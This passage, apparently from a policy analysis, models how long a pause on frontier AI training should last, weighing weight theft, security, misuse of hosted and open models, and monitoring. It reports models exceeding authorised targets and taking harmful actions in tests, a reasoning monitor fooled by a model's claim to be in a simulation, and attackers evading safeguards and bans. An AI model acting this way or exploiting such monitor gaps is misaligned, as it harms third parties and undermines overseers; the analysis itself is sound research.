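| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Even 31.8 months is well short of the five-year hold in Plan A. An agreement that also limited new chips would last longer, because growth in computing power shortens the catch-up time.

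But Gan invented the payoffs, and the dates depend heavily on them. When he uses the risks from his takeoff scenario, which has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond isn't believable. With a 25 percent risk at full speed, the agreement can hold for only the first few days, because the countries gain too little from it to make monitoring worthwhile.

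The model also leaves out sudden theft. If the trailing country stole the leader's weights, it would reach the frontier at once and could take the lead as soon as it broke the agreement. Gan's closest case is a pause between two equal countries. No agreement can begin if a six-month lead is enough for a decisive advantage, but one can hold for 12.4 months if it takes a 12-month lead. Those countries also have equal computing power, which stealing weights would not give the trailing country, so a real agreement might last somewhat longer after a theft than in this case.

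### Whether a pause gives time to improve security

Advocates can reply that a pause lets companies fix their security, which was one of Amodei's reasons for delaying pretraining, but this helps little unless the improvements come early. The two-year pause with *q* at 5 percent lasts 14 months on average. Cutting *q* to 1 percent after six months raises that average to 17.4 months, while making the same cut after 18 months raises it only to 14.2.

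Companies can do some security work quickly, such as limiting how many people have access to the weights, keeping all copies on a few closely watched systems and checking the office software they buy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that companies could start on the first three levels of protection for their methods right away. Infobae's writer argues that companies neglect this sort of work because it takes time away from the next model. A pause removes much of that pressure, and Anthropic reassigned some of its product engineers to security in 2026.

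Protection against a determined state takes much longer. According to Thiergart and colleagues, companies have to plan special buildings, secure hardware and staff vetting years ahead. Chip makers also need years to develop some of the security features that current AI chips lack. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but they can only do so if they have already made these preparations. A one-year pause that began in late 2026 would end before the task force's target date.

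SL5 would also restrict what companies do with their models. The draft standard keeps protected models on a network with no outside connection. That suits a model a company uses only internally, but customers could not reach such a model over the internet. RAND thought that protecting models in commercial use at this level needed further research.

Safety researchers who study a model's inner workings would have to work in an even more isolated part of the network, where every program needs testing and approval before it can run. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights. Measures this strict would lower *q*, but they could also lower *m*, so a company might do better to reserve them for its most dangerous models and let researchers work more freely on the rest.

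## Misuse of models already available

Criminals can misuse a model without stealing its weights, because most developers sell access to their models and some give the weights away. A pause on training doesn't stop either practice. How much this misuse adds to the background hazard *w* depends on what people can do with today's models and whether anyone can take those models away.

### Cyberattacks so far

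Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company noticed in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation on its own, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

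This way of working spread quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company broke up between December 2025 and August 2026, and by then it was seeing the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated. Four of the cases were:

| Attacker | Targets | Some of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, probably working for the state | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Stole email from makers of drone parts and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body |
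| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Software companies, an airline and others | Took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company, with AI agents doing nearly all the work |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency |
| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Copied about 140,000 records, some of which listed people's political opinions |

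Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not typical of misuse. But the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its stronger Fable and Mythos models, so a pause that only prevented stronger models would not have stopped any of these cases.

Other organisations reported similar attacks in November 2026. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that found and exploited software flaws without a person directing each step. Google's researchers found that such tools leave obvious traces, which should help defenders for now. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*,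 2026).

The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 80 reported attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself, rather than only helping a person, in 16 percent of the 2025 cases and 45 percent of the 2026 cases. Part of the increase may come from people looking harder, because the database counts published reports, and some entries rest on thin evidence. Parekh reports that attackers exploited 22 previously unknown software flaws in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025. This count depends less on spotting AI, but AI may not be responsible for all of the increase.

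### What the strongest models can do in tests

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a test on a simulated company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

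AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the older version. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulation that the older one had failed to complete.

Real networks are often harder to attack than simulated ones. In the first simulation, the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended organisations by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

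These tests also show that capabilities can grow without a new model. The newer version had the same name as the old one, and AISI warned that its view of what frontier AI can do can change with later versions of a model. Performance was still improving at the most computing power AISI allowed per attempt. A pause would therefore need to cover further training of finished models, and even then attackers could get better results by using more computing power on each attack.

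On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. Two days later it released Astra widely with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). The classification is based on what Astra could do with the right tools and access, so it doesn't measure how often customers will get past those protections.

### Biological weapons

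The best experimental evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 people with little experience attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the others only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

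The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range included no benefit. Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed an important effect.

The models also dated from mid-2025. Anthropic says that its models from that year were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

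These findings are consistent with the trial. Novices may fail because they lack practical skill in the laboratory, while a trained team could save months on planning and analysis. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help, but a trial with experienced biologists would be more informative about the people Anthropic is worried about.

Anthropic also published five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could have medical and military uses. In one, its filters blocked a request about making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, for work planned at a military institute. In another, the filters limited a bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. But in a third, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a whole grant application on how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system.

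These cases are evidence that researchers linked to states want these models and will evade restrictions to get them, but they do not show that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims.

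### Hosted models, whose access can be cut

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can change its safeguards or turn it off. For example, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, within a week of their launch. Fable 5 had been open to everyone and Mythos 5 only to partner organisations, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

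That afternoon, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. A memo from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

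The suspension shows that a government can get a hosted model switched off within hours, but it is much less clear that this made anyone safer. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. If so, an attacker could have switched to another model. Anthropic's older models, which people had been misusing, stayed available throughout.

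Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, so recalling a model over one narrow failure would stop nearly all new releases. This is a good argument against such a low threshold for withdrawal, but it is weaker when a model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere, which is also when withdrawing it would do the most good.

A training pause alone leaves the monthly risk from hosted models roughly unchanged, because the same people can still use the same models. It does prevent the increase that a stronger successor might bring, and it gives the developer time to improve its filters and find attackers. But bans don't always stop attackers. The people behind the platform for the mosquito-borne virus research were back within days of a ban, and they began sending other companies' models requests that Claude would refuse.

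Faster detection therefore reduces the share of time an attacker is active. If a developer takes 20 days to notice an attacker, who then needs 5 days to return under a new name, the attacker is active 80 percent of the time. Cutting detection to 5 days lowers this to 50 percent. Stolen accounts make detection harder because the attacker's requests look like those of a paying customer. The French-speaking activist ran the campaign for a month using only other people's access keys.

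Pausing releases can also keep people on models with worse safeguards. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports that, in tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cyber requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. Sol therefore let through about five times as many requests as Astra (41 percent versus 8.5 percent). If attackers made the same requests to both, replacing Sol with Astra would reduce the harm unless each request that got through did more than about five times as much damage with Astra. A company might get much of this benefit without releasing a stronger model by adding the newer filters to the old one.

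### Open-weight models, which cannot be recalled

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't stop misuse by banning accounts or shutting down a server. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) says that safeguards are modestly effective for hosted models, but that sophisticated users can turn to open models, which are already powerful enough for many purposes. He concludes that policy on open models must focus on limiting the damage from misuse.

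Attackers already combine commercial models with privately run ones. The automated system that Google found used both commercial and locally run models, according to a Romanian news report, *Google* (2026). In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese military researcher used Claude alongside a model on a private network. Banning the researcher from Claude did not affect the private model.

Copying a hosted model's abilities can also produce an open model without its safeguards. Anthropic found that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when few of those answers concern biology or hacking. Filtering out dangerous questions would therefore not be enough to prevent a copy from gaining these abilities.

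If only the leading closed-model companies paused, the monthly risk from open-weight models would keep rising as other developers published stronger ones. Those developers are only a few months behind, so withdrawing a hosted model might keep its abilities from attackers for about that long. A pause that covered every developer would stop new releases but would not reduce the risk from the weights already published. That risk might still rise. Rescorla expects people to keep finding new uses for existing models even if AI progress stopped, and adapting a finished model costs far less than training one.

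A pause therefore keeps the option of withdrawing a dangerous model only if it starts before the model's weights are public.

### Restricted versions for vetted users

Developers can also offer a model's most dangerous abilities only to people they have vetted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this with Astra's strongest cyber tools and warned that the safeguards on the public version might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic thinks the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only this way, because a filter cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher who asks the same question.

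Checking users has the same difficulty, though to a lesser degree. A scientist in a weapons programme may have a real post at a respected institute and may not know the programme's purpose. Still, a developer that knows who its users are can look at each user's whole project instead of judging each question separately.

Someone could also take over a vetted user's access. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. The risk grows with the number of approved users. If each approved organisation had a 0.2 percent chance per month of losing control of its access, the monthly chance of at least one such loss would be about 10 percent with 50 organisations and 63 percent with 500. The developer could then cut off the stolen access if it noticed the theft.

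A training pause keeps this risk low only if the developer doesn't relax its access rules. OpenAI planned to expand access to Astra's advanced tools after starting with a small group, and the stronger version of Mythos Preview also went to partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Either company could keep adding users during a pause. They would have a good reason to, since the users include people who find and repair security flaws, but the terms of a pause would have to limit how far access could expand.

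### How much of the damage belongs in *w*

Most documented misuse adds little to *w*, which includes only irreversible catastrophes. Extortionists want victims who can pay, and spies want to stay hidden, so neither has much reason to cause a collapse. A thousand more data thefts would do great harm but would not bring humanity closer to an irreversible catastrophe. A government may still want to restrict models because of that harm, but it should count the harm separately from *w*, as Bostrom's calculation does with ordinary deaths.

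Attacks on power, water or hospitals could kill many people, and a large one might start a war, but the known attacks on infrastructure have been far less severe. If Scher and colleagues are right that humanity could probably recover even from new biological weapons, misuse contributes almost nothing to *w*.

Someone who thinks a pandemic could be irreversible has to estimate how much models add to a danger that existed before them. The following original illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that without AI there would be one serious attempt a year to cause a devastating pandemic, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an irreversible catastrophe, or about 0.008 percent a month. Only the increase caused by AI counts toward *w*. The last column uses the earlier inputs of *m* = 0.05 and *A* = 0.5, holds *w* constant, and assumes no other source of background hazard.

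| Effect of existing models | Added to *w* per month | Best length of pause |
|---|---|---|
| Success is 1.4 times as likely | 0.003 percent | 11 years |
| Success is 10 times as likely | 0.075 percent | Almost 6 years |
| Success is 10 times as likely, and there are 10 times as many attempts | 0.8 percent | 22 months |

The 1.4 comes from the trial, which measured success at one laboratory task, and that is very different from success at a whole attack. The last row matters most for the length of a pause, because models that led many more people to try and made success much more likely would add about 250 times as much to *w* as the modest improvement in the first row. The trial cannot rule this out for 2026 models, and counts of cyberattacks provide almost no evidence about it.

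## Whether the monthly risk falls or rises during a pause

The earlier illustration held the background hazard *w* constant, while in Gan's model it falls as fast as research removes later danger. Either assumption could be wrong. The hazard can fall during a pause as developers repair existing models and software owners fix flaws in their software. It can also rise as companies run more copies of the same models, find ways to make them more capable and give them more responsibility. Whether it rises or falls matters little in a pause of a few months, but can decide whether a pause of several years helps at all.

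### The best length when *w* changes

Suppose that *w* changes at a continuous rate of *r* a month, so that it equals *w*e^(*rt*) after *t* months. A pause of δ months then leaves a total hazard of

*w*(e^(*r*δ) − 1)/*r* + *A*e^(−*m*δ)

As before, the pause should end when the cost of a further month, now *w*e^(*r*δ), equals the saving, *mA*e^(−*m*δ). This gives a best length of

δ\* = ln(*mA*/*w*)/(*m* + *r*)

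provided that *m* + *r* is positive and the first month is worthwhile. The table uses the earlier inputs of *m* = 0.05, *A* = 0.5 and a starting *w* of 1 percent a month. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe is 39.3 percent.

| Monthly change in *w* (*r*) | Best length of pause | Probability of catastrophe at that length | Probability after a five-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 (doubles in 14 months) | 9 months | 35 percent | 98 percent |
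| +0.02 (doubles in 35 months) | 13 months | 34 percent | 69 percent |
| 0 | 18 months | 32 percent | 46 percent |
| −0.03 (halves in 23 months) | 46 months | 26 percent | 26 percent |
| −0.05 (halves in 14 months) | No limit | Approaches 18 percent | 19 percent |

A government that expects a constant *w* would choose 18 months. If *w* actually grows at 0.05, a pause of that length achieves nothing, because the extra exposure cancels the benefit of what the researchers learn. If *w* falls at 0.03 instead, ending the pause at 18 months leaves a 29 percent risk, only three points higher than with the best length. The 98 percent in the top row rests on the strong assumption that *w* keeps growing at the same rate for five years and ends up 20 times as high.

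When *w* falls as fast as *A*, *m* + *r* is zero and the pause has no finite best length. This is Gan's case, in which the risk added by each further month and the risk it removes shrink at the same rate.

If *w* falls even faster, a short pause can be worse than no pause or a long one. If *w* starts at 3 percent and *r* is −0.1, any pause shorter than about eight months adds risk, but a two-year pause lowers the probability from 39.3 to about 34.5 percent. This could happen if existing models were very dangerous at first and developers needed several months to fix them.

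In practice *w* has several parts, which probably won't all change at the same rate. If 0.7 points of the 1 percent come from models on developers' own servers and fall at 5 percent a month, while the other 0.3 points come from open-weight or stolen models and stay constant, the best length for the pause is about 36 months. Most of the hazard falls as fast as *A*, but the hazard from open-weight or stolen models, which nobody can repair, eventually makes further waiting harmful.

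### Repairing the models

The best evidence that developers could repair known faults quickly comes from an August 2026 experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each on a small model for about half an hour, and built on whatever scored best.

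To prevent cheating, the researchers never showed the agents the test questions, and they kept one test for each problem entirely hidden. In all ten cases, the top-ranked method improved on the untreated model's score on the hidden test. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. However, the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and luck inflates the agents' figure because it is the best of about 150 attempts. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that also reduced several failures with little human help.

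This supports a falling *w* for faults that are already identified and measurable. The main experiments used open-weight models with at most 7 billion weights, far smaller than any frontier model. However, the agents also reduced all ten failures at once on models with 32 and 72 billion weights. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. That is a problem for faults like those behind the 2026 break-ins, which the developers' tests had missed.

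Anthropic's models improved once the company knew about those faults. Anthropic simulated the situation in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. OpenAI reports a larger change on a test inspired by the Hugging Face attack, where GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulated attacks, which is a reason not to rely on Astra's result in OpenAI's test.

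All these improvements came with newer models, so a pause that forbids all training would block fixes to existing models as well as the development of more capable ones. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced one of the faults involved, a tendency to explain away evidence that the model was dealing with the real internet. A developer could presumably give an old model the same exercises if the pause allowed it. Otherwise, *w* could fall only through better monitoring and stronger defences outside the model.

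### Watching them more closely

Monitoring can improve while the model stays the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval before most actions, and users gave it 97 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that replaces most of these requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent and showed each one a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, and the automated check stopped 89 percent. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

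The check also improved. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work. After Anthropic strengthened the check in response, the share of missed attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

But the automated check is meant to let Claude work for longer without interruption. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with human approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. If the same ratio held for all sessions, running 2.6 times as many sessions would cancel the gain. The ratio may also be misleading, because users chose which mode to work in, and cautious people may have chosen differently from careless ones.

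Monitoring is particularly weak against the behaviour that worries Anthropic most. In its tests, new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour seen in the break-ins. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

### Fixing the software that models attack

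A model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's maintainers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. By late May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

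The Firefox figures suggest why a pause could help defenders. Each stronger model uncovers a new batch of flaws, so defenders never catch up while models keep improving. If models stop improving, they can find only a limited number of flaws in existing software, and maintainers can work through them. New software will add more flaws, and attackers can search harder with the same model, but neither should matter as much as a large jump in ability.

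So far, repairs lag far behind discoveries. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and expected nearly 3,900 of its findings to be real flaws of high or critical severity. It had reported 530 such flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they had no time to write the repairs. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and users then have to install the new version.

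Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) finds it suspicious that so few flaws had been fixed and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. The post also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If that is right, the unrepaired flaws are a more pressing danger, since attackers can find them with publicly available models. Part of Anthropic's explanation is that maintainers normally get 90 days, most of which had not yet passed. Companies that repair their own code are faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

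Anthropic warns that the period when flaws are found quickly but repaired slowly "presents new risks". Cyber risk could therefore rise in the first months of a pause and fall later, which a single value of *r* cannot describe. That would favour either a pause long enough for the repairs to be made or one that starts after most of them are complete.

### More copies with wider permissions

In Gan's model, the hazard doesn't depend on the number of AI copies, even though computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause. If doubling the number of copies doubled the hazard, the growth in computing power alone would add about 0.116 a month to *r*.

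That would overturn Gan's result that a worthwhile pause is worth extending forever. Let *g* be the growth rate of exposure, and let research protect existing models fully, as he assumes. Then *r* equals *g* − *m*, and the best length becomes

δ\* = ln(*mA*/*w*)/*g*

This is about 34 months with Gan's starting values and *g* at 0.116, and about 8 months with the inputs in the table above. Any steady growth in exposure, however slow, eventually makes further waiting harmful, even if research protects existing models just as well as future ones.

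Danger may not grow in proportion to the number of copies, because many of them will do harmless work and some will defend against the others. But a group of agents can do things that one agent can't, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Anthropic summarises a study in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

AI use has been growing. According to Anthropic, the share of software projects on GitHub that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. But companies released many stronger models over the same period, so it is unclear how much use would have grown without them.

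Permissions offer better evidence, because people seem to loosen them even when the model doesn't change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that habit and trust were partly responsible. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the ability that models have but users don't yet let them use, and this overhang would still exist when a pause began.

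The same study gives reasons not to expect endless growth. The longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

Some permissions also have a natural limit. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of command-line users of Claude Code had given it standing permission for at least some commands, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. At that pace it would reach 100 percent in about a year. If danger were proportional to this share, *w* would double and then stop growing from this cause. Companies can still give models larger kinds of authority, as the growth in internal autonomy at Anthropic shows, and those have no similar limit.

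Some changes both lower and raise the risk. In October 2026, Anthropic let more security professionals who pass its checks use its strongest models with fewer blocks on cyber requests. These professionals can find and repair more flaws, but more people now have access that a criminal could steal.

### More ability from the same weights

A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that passes it information, carries out its commands and controls what it can remember. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported both scores on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

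With the first harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second also preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long records instead of dropping them. The two headline scores used different settings for how long the model thinks, but the gap was almost as large when both used the maximum setting, at 62.7 and 98.6 percent. With the first harness, longer thinking raised the score from 17.5 percent at the low setting to 62.7 percent at the maximum. With the second, the score was above 96 percent at every setting.

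ARC Prize cautions that only the first harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the second measures what a model can do with features its own developer designed. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

The two scores come from the same day, so they don't show a gain over time, but they do show that a safety test with a poor harness can badly underestimate a model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent after the company enabled two settings. But ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming agent already used both settings, so customers had the extra ability all along. The discovery was therefore a reason to raise one's estimate of *w*,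 not a sign that *w* itself had gone up. A real increase in *w* requires a technique that people were not yet using.

Software can make existing models more capable, at least weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote software to guide GPT-5.4-mini through four sets of problems. The small model averaged 48.8 percent across the sets without help. With the best guidance, it scored 100 percent on one set and 80 percent on a harder one, and it beat an unguided, much larger model on all four. During a pause, the best existing models could do the same for cheap models that many more people can run.

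Frontier models may have less to gain from elaborate harnesses. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares an elaborate search program with a plain harness on machine-learning tasks. Weaker models did better with the elaborate program, but stronger ones did as well or better with the plain harness. The proposed explanation is that developers now teach models these ways of working during training. This also fits the Astra result, since the first harness removed a memory that OpenAI's models learn to rely on.

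Cheap further training can improve a model more than a new harness can, and many people would not regard it as building a new model. On CyberGym, a test of finding and triggering software flaws, *CyberFactory* (2026) raised the score of an open-weight Qwen model from 29.6 to 58.1 percent by training it on security work. The paper also reports that another open-weight model, given only a set of written instructions, did slightly better in 15 minutes than it had in an hour without them.

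*Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports gains of 41.5, 21.0 and 8.7 percentage points for three open-weight models, with the smallest gain for the model that started highest. All three remained well below GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 85.6 and 83.1 percent. These results suggest that open-weight models could close part of the gap to the frontier during a pause, without new pretraining. This is a reason to expect *r* to be positive for the part of *w* that comes from models nobody can recall, although causing an irreversible catastrophe would take much more than a high score on one cyber test.

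### What data would reveal *r*

A developer could learn most from tracking serious incidents per hour of work by its agents, with the models held fixed. If that rate falls, repairs and monitoring are working. Total incidents equal the rate multiplied by the hours worked, so they can still rise if use grows faster than the rate falls.

Neither number is available today. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it can't reliably tell which requests from its other business customers belong to the same agent, so it can't count those agents' hours. Companies would also have to search old and new records with the same monitor, since better monitoring finds more incidents.

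The incident rate depends just as much on which records are searched. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, though both describe the same company's models. Rates per record are also harder to interpret than rates per hour, because a record can cover a few seconds or, as in these incidents, up to 34 hours.

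A trend in rare incidents also takes a long time to detect. Suppose that use and monitoring stay the same and the incident rate grows by about 5% a month. A company with 20 incidents in the first half of a year would expect 27 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. It would need about 77 in the first half and 104 in the second for the increase to be clear, at twice the normal random variation. Nobody should be willing to wait for that many serious incidents, so companies would have to count minor ones and assume that serious ones follow the same trend.

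Tests could show sooner whether the monthly risk is falling or rising. Every few months, a developer could give the same frozen model the best available harness and tools and measure whether it can do more harm. The developer could also repeat the same simulated attacks against up-to-date copies of common software to see whether defences had improved. These tests would be easier to interpret during a pause, because models normally change before anyone can tell what else has changed.
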